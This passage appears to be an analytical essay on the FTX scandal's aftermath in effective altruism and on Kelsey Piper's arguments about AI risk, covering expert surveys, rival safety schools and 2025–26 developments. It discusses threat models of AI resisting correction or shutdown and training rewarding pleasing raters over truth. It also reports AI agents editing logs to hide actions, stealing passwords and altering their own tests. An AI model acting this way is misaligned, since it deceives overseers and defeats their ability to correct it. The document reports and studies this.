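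In 2024, MacAskill said publicly that he had heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, and he described complaints that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager who took too many risks. TIME's sources said that some of the warnings came before the April 2018 confrontation and that they concerned dishonesty as well as management. MacAskill also said he did not recall seeing the July 2022 Slack message. The public record doesn't resolve the conflict between these accounts.

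### The investigation and the reforms

The Effective Ventures investigation was the obvious place to resolve the conflict, but its published finding covered only knowledge of the fraud, not the earlier warnings about Bankman-Fried's character and business methods.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm in 2023 over its handling of FTX before and after the collapse. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, posted the following year, she called the investigation narrow and said it mainly concerned the organisation's legal exposure. Most of the results were never made public. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then shown no interest in reform. She supported repaying the FTX estate and splitting up Effective Ventures, but she wanted an external inquiry with public results and a clear account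 of who, if anyone, leads the movement.

Her post is the judgment of a former insider, and she gave few details that an outsider could check. Rob Bensinger, a forum member who also wanted an inquiry, thought the investigation might have been somewhat broader than its critics said, but its scope remained private, so outsiders couldn't tell. When he asked someone involved in the movement's response why no wider inquiry had followed, the person blamed overwork, lawyers' advice not to talk about FTX, old confidentiality agreements and the risk of subpoenas. The person added that many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather dull.

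That last reason is the least persuasive, because an inquiry would have examined the leaders' own judgment. Their silence during the legal investigation is easier to defend. But the investigation ended in the summer of 2023, and the fuller public explanation MacAskill had said he hoped to give did not come until 2024.

In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (October 2024), Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, described the changes Effective Ventures had made to its board, financial controls, donor checks and whistleblowing channels. He had earlier told the *Washington Post* that the organisation had reformed its governance by replacing leaders on the board and staff. But Kagan was among those who left the board, and she did so because she thought the response was inadequate. New board members are therefore weak evidence of reform by themselves. The financial controls and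 donor checks are more promising, since they could stop a charity from relying on a donor's reputation.

### Arguments for stronger institutions

Two essays in Vox, neither by Piper, argued for changing how the movement is run. In December 2022, Matthews blamed a "deeply immature and myopic" culture that had enabled Bankman-Fried, rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism in themselves. He urged the movement to copy the practices of older philanthropic institutions, take fewer risks and build much stronger guardrails against anyone else like Bankman-Fried. He did not want people to give up on effective altruism, which he credited with saving lives.

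Cremer's criticism extended to how the movement forms its opinions. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, she wrote that personal connections and a growing party line had begun to determine which ideas succeeded. When she pointed this out, people praised her and agreed with her but did very little about it. She wanted the movement to rely on well-designed institutions instead of the good judgment of a few individuals, so she did not think finding wiser leaders would be enough.

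In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2022) thought the passage about the movement's immature culture was the most accurate part of Matthews's essay. But he felt "very conflicted" about the essay as a whole, and thought Matthews then took these criticisms in an importantly mistaken direction.

A commenter on Kagan's post argued against expecting too much from better use of warnings. They compared the movement to a bank whose main protection against fraud was hoping that its executives would hear rumours. If such a bank suffered a fraud, people would tell it to adopt proper controls, not tell its executives to listen to rumours more carefully. The commenter suggested that companies founded to earn money for charity could volunteer for some of the rules that bind publicly traded firms.

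Another commenter replied that "rumour" was a misleading word for former colleagues' accounts of serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. Oliver Habryka, a forum member, drew the opposite conclusion from the bank comparison. He thought the movement's leaders still relied on rumours as their main defence, and that a proper study of how this had failed with FTX might persuade them to build something better.

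The 2018 episode supports a version of these proposals that relies on independent investigators. CEA already had a board, and its trustees reportedly discussed the allegations against Bankman-Fried. According to one person CEA's investigators contacted, CEA also carried out an internal investigation in 2019, partly run by MacAskill, who was Bankman-Fried's friend. More procedures of that kind might have changed little. An investigator with no ties to Bankman-Fried and no hope of receiving his money would have had a better chance of making a difference.

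## Her case for working on AI risk

On 28 November 2022, twelve days after her interview with Bankman-Fried appeared, Piper published *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they’re creating* in Vox. Writing for readers new to the subject, she made four claims, which rest on very different kinds of evidence: AI systems were improving quickly, their makers understood them poorly, a capable system might pursue its goals against human wishes, and competition discouraged companies from slowing down.

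### The argument of the Vox essay

Piper's evidence for fast progress was mostly what AI could already do. AI systems translated well, wrote passable college essays and helped programmers write code, and DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structure of almost every known protein. The gains came from deep learning, a method in which a large network of simple artificial neurons learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told her in 2019 that such systems were "scalable", meaning they kept improving as developers made them bigger and trained them longer on more data. GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model, could generally do what its predecessor GPT-2 could not.

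This is the best supported part of her argument, because anyone could test the systems. The claim that the trend would continue was an extrapolation, though she could fairly say that nobody had yet found its limits. One of her examples was weaker than it looked. *New AI risk intro from Vox*, an EA Forum post, recommended the essay as one of the best introductions for newcomers, but pointed out that her source for saying that college professors were in despair only described how chatbots could, in theory, do homework.

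Piper next argued that developers did not know why their systems worked. Small changes often improved a model's performance for reasons engineers could not explain, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, got harder as models grew. She cited no measurements for this and relied on what people in the field reported. She also asked GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. It offered to help children who struggled with reading, while the bracketed text described collecting data on them to control people. Piper told readers that GPT-3 was following her instructions, not plotting. She took the exchange only as evidence that a fairly simple model could produce reassurances and harmful plans side by side.

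Her explanation of why a capable system might resist correction rests almost entirely on reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, argued that developers reward behaviour that looks good to them in training, which would push a system to look as good as possible even when that meant disregarding what they intended. A system could therefore end up with a goal its makers never chose. The next step comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a system that makes high-quality decisions anticipates interference and avoids it. Correcting a system or shutting it down interferes with its goal, so it has a reason to resist even if it is neither conscious nor hostile.

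Russell also gave a technical reason to expect bad side effects. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If the objective counts a factory's output but not its smoke, nothing in the objective limits the smoke. Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, added that a plane crash or a nuclear leak does passive damage, whereas an AI with bad objectives would actively work to keep its power.

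Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, rejected all this. When asked why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, he said it wouldn't. His answer doesn't address Russell's argument, which doesn't require the system to desire power, only to have a goal that people might obstruct. The assumption that training produces a system with a stable goal is more doubtful, and in 2022 Piper had no experiment showing that it does.

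Piper's premise about competition combined reported facts with reasoning about incentives. Companies were spending billions of dollars to overcome the limits of their models, and they largely regulated themselves. Slowing down might help most, she thought, but large technology companies would hate it, and many people in Washington feared that China would get ahead, a fear she thought had some basis. She also noticed that people who thought AI would never be powerful often sided with the companies against regulation because they considered it pointless. The premise explains why companies might go ahead despite a danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

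### What AI researchers believe

Piper based the claim in her headline on a survey from the summer of 2022. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI's effects would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", although the median respondent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

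Piper described the result as the belief of nearly half of "the smartest people working on AI". That overstates it, since most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey team tried to limit this problem by usually offering payment and not mentioning AI risk in its invitation, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

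"Extremely bad" could also cover disasters short of extinction, so the team asked two further questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answers were 5 percent for AI advances in general, from 149 people, and 10 percent for a failure to control AI, from 162 people. It is odd that the second figure is higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Grace (2022), who led the survey, suggested this might be because different people received each question. Grace's better evidence that experts were "increasingly" afraid is that 69 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 percent in 2016.

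In the newest comparable survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, 38 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, down from 48 percent on a like-for-like basis, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Other wordings of the question raised the share to as much as 51 percent, so the fall may not mean much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which was higher because some people gave very large numbers. At the Harvard event described in the same paper, a self-selected audience gave a median of about 50 percent.

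That 2023 survey was still the standard reference in November 2026, when Kauk asked 241 language models its extinction question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their answers don't count as new expert opinion because, as Kauk notes, the models probably learned from published polls.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety.

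The surveys' record on timelines is another reason not to treat these percentages as forecasts. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* showed that the 2016 survey's median date for machines surpassing human workers moved from 2061 to 2138 depending on how the question was asked. Respondents to the 2022 survey expected five tasks to take AI between four and ten years, and ChatGPT managed all five about three months later. These errors make the experts less credible as forecasters, but they help Piper's first premise because the experts had underestimated the speed of progress. The surveys can't establish that the probability of extinction is 5 or 10 percent, but they do show that serious concern was common among researchers.

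### The rival schools in the field guide

Piper's essay *A Field Guide to AI Safety* appeared in Asterisk magazine in June 2023. A month earlier, leading academics and the heads of AI companies had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Piper asked why anyone who believed this would build the technology. She answered that such people disagreed profoundly about what the danger was, and therefore about which work would help.

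She traced the worry about AI back to the beginnings of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his colleague I. J. Good explained how this might happen quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". For decades afterwards, few people outside small futurist communities asked how to make such a machine safe.

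Eliezer Yudkowsky and the organisation he founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built on Good's idea. They expect AI to cross a threshold and then improve itself so fast that people have no time to learn from mistakes. On this view, a nearly safe system is little use because its far more powerful successor won't be close to safe, and people should stop building powerful AI until they understand it much better. Yudkowsky put the chance that superhuman AI would kill everyone at about 99 percent under anything like current conditions. Piper thought a weak version of the idea was very likely true, since even the AI of 2023 helped programmers and so probably sped up the development of its successors. She considered the strong version much more uncertain.

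Holden Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and others around Open Philanthropy expect AI to become more powerful gradually. Much of their concern is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training an AI in about 1500. The AI would get a lower rating for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun than for denying it, so the training would teach it to please its raters rather than tell the truth. Such systems could still be very profitable, so companies might fill the economy with billions of them. The systems could then take control through their numbers, speed and access to resources, even if they were no cleverer than people.

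Because these researchers expect gradual change, they think work on existing systems can help with later ones. They recommend measuring what models can do, finding ways to detect deception, and developing safety methods that companies will adopt even when customers don't demand them. They also think keeping people in charge of things like microchip supply chains would make an AI takeover harder.

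Many researchers at AI companies are more optimistic. They expect current methods to be roughly sufficient and mistakes to be obvious and easy to fix. If unsafe systems are also too unreliable to sell, companies will make them safe in order to make money, so there is little reason to slow down. Piper called LeCun's claim to have a method that would guarantee safe behaviour "false and, frankly, unserious". But she thought it was too soon to rule out an ordinary engineering solution, even though engineers were still constantly patching loopholes in their models.

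Piper says disagreements about AI risk surprisingly often depend on questions outside computer science, such as how easily an AI could design bacteria that outcompete natural ones. If that were easy, in her view, taking over the world would be fairly simple.

Piper concluded, without choosing a school of thought, that with so much uncertainty, "high-stakes decisions shouldn't be made unilaterally by whoever gets there first". Nobody would let a plane take off, she wrote, if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. Her conclusion is attractive because it doesn't require agreement on the probability of disaster. But the comparison is incomplete, because grounding a plane is safe and cheap, while a company that stops may give the lead to a less careful rival. She also did not say who should make the decision instead.

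### Rich donors and the worry about AI

Bankman-Fried's disgrace gave critics a reason to distrust the whole subject of AI risk. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published during his trial, named him and Elon Musk as two of the biggest proponents of the idea of an AI apocalypse and linked both men to effective altruism. A cynic might think the warnings kept them in the news and made them look like visionaries, though the article allowed that the two men might be sincere.

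Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who paid to promote it. Bankman-Fried's dishonesty has no bearing on whether training produces systems that deceive their makers. Piper also shows that rich donors didn't invent the worry, since Turing and Good described it decades before FTX existed. In the 2016 survey, the year before Bankman-Fried founded Alameda, nearly half of the researchers wanted more safety research. But the age of an idea is no evidence that it is true, so her premises still need independent support.

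Her history is much less useful for judging whether donors distorted which work people did and who was heard, though it gives some reason for concern. Piper estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people were working on making extremely powerful AI do what its creators want. In a field that small, the Future Fund's $20 million for AI could change a good deal. Open Philanthropy was a major funder, and its staff held one of the main rival views of the problem. Piper described the rival views fairly but did not ask whether researchers who agreed with Open Philanthropy's staff found it easier to get money.

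Some of her own material came through the same network. According to the issue's masthead, Effective Ventures sponsored Asterisk and Open Philanthropy funded it. The Future Fund gave AI Impacts a grant to repeat its expert survey, so Bankman-Fried's money may have helped pay for the figures she quoted or for the 2023 round. None of this shows that anyone changed a result. To measure how much funding distorted the research, someone would have to compare the projects that donors accepted with those they refused, and see which researchers left the field for lack of money.

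The criticism has continued without Bankman-Fried. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, and notes that the fundraising body Manifund recently hired Caroline Ellison. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. If Williams is right, money has made the movement too gentle with AI companies, which is nearly the reverse of the older complaint in New Lines Magazine that rich men were exaggerating the danger.

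Piper did not separate AI risk from FTX in either essay, and neither mentions the exchange. She came closest when she denied that worry about extinction was a "decoy" from present harms, and told readers who found that worry too convenient for corporations that some of its supporters consider every AI company's work indefensible. That answers a charge about companies, not donors. One can reasonably infer from her arguments that her case survives Bankman-Fried's disgrace.

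### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Her premise about progress has held up well. Yudkowsky, So8res (the forum name of Nate Soares, MIRI's president) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed the year since the book of that name came out. They recalled that in 2025, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, became able to do software jobs lasting hours. By March 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state.

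The premise about resisting control has changed most, because there are now real cases to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that AI systems can now edit their own logs to hide what they did, steal passwords, and take over the computers they run on to alter the tests meant to assess them. They sometimes do so without being asked.

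This behaviour fits Cotra's argument closely, since a system that earns rewards for passing tests has a reason to tamper with them. It also supports Russell's point that a capable system will work around obstacles. It is weaker evidence that these systems have lasting goals of their own, because an agent can break rules to finish one task without having any goal beyond it. Yudkowsky and colleagues go further and describe groups of agents that chose leaders, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves for the group. But they are campaigning for a ban, and the agents' actions alone don't prove the motives they describe.

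Experts have also become more outspoken. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned and said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic saw a decent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026) reported the resignation in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* but rejected the prediction. Coxon's claim is one man's estimate of his colleagues' opinions, which is weaker evidence than a survey.

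In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied that the two companies cannot create superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, but that trying could still do damage. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book called its thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The 2026 incidents suggest that alignment is hard with current methods, but they are little evidence of whether an AI could defeat humanity.

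### Piper's views since 2025

In her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in The Argument as *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Piper accepted about half of their case. She agreed that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity if it didn't care about people, and compared plans for containing it with five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid. After reading the book, she was as uncertain as before about whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to prevent that outcome. She also didn't think Yudkowsky and Soares had shown that every existing plan was doomed.

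She mainly objected to two assumptions they barely defended, that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. She thought the weakest part of their argument was the claim that a company could stumble into superintelligence overnight, which would make waiting reckless. She guessed that current projects would produce AI that was superintelligent in some respects and far from it in others.

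Piper called herself one of the "centrists" whom Yudkowsky finds unbearable, people who want to study AI more closely as it gets stronger. She did not share his near certainty of disaster, but she came close to his policy. She wrote that "no one should be building superintelligence" and that the United States should forbid it and work with other countries to stop it elsewhere, though she doubted that the world would agree to a ban without proof of the danger. In this review she explained Yudkowsky's position by comparing AI to a plane that experts would ground, a comparison she had also made in 2023.

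On 2 April 2026, Piper was the guest on the podcast episode *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All*. The host's summary lists the extinction debate, the risk that AI will make destructive bioweapons easier to build, and how her views on effective altruism have shaped her understanding of AI. So although her case for taking AI risk seriously need not depend on FTX, she did not come to the subject independently of effective altruism.

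By September 2026, Piper's emphasis had moved from the goals a superintelligence might have to what the companies were planning. She reported that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people only reading reports and checking that the systems are still on task. The companies were thus planning for the intelligence explosion Good had described. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Piper argued that there won't be enough people to monitor so many agents, so the companies will have to rely on AI to do it. She was convinced that the public would try to stop this if people knew about it, and she wanted governments to regulate the companies.

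Much of her evidence comes from the companies' own announcements. In her book review, she pointed out that executives promise superintelligence to investors while assuring Congress that everything is fine, so their timetables may be inflated. Her case for regulation doesn't depend on whether they meet those timetables. She wrote in the same review that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, she doubted anyone would spend long wondering whether the company was overselling it.
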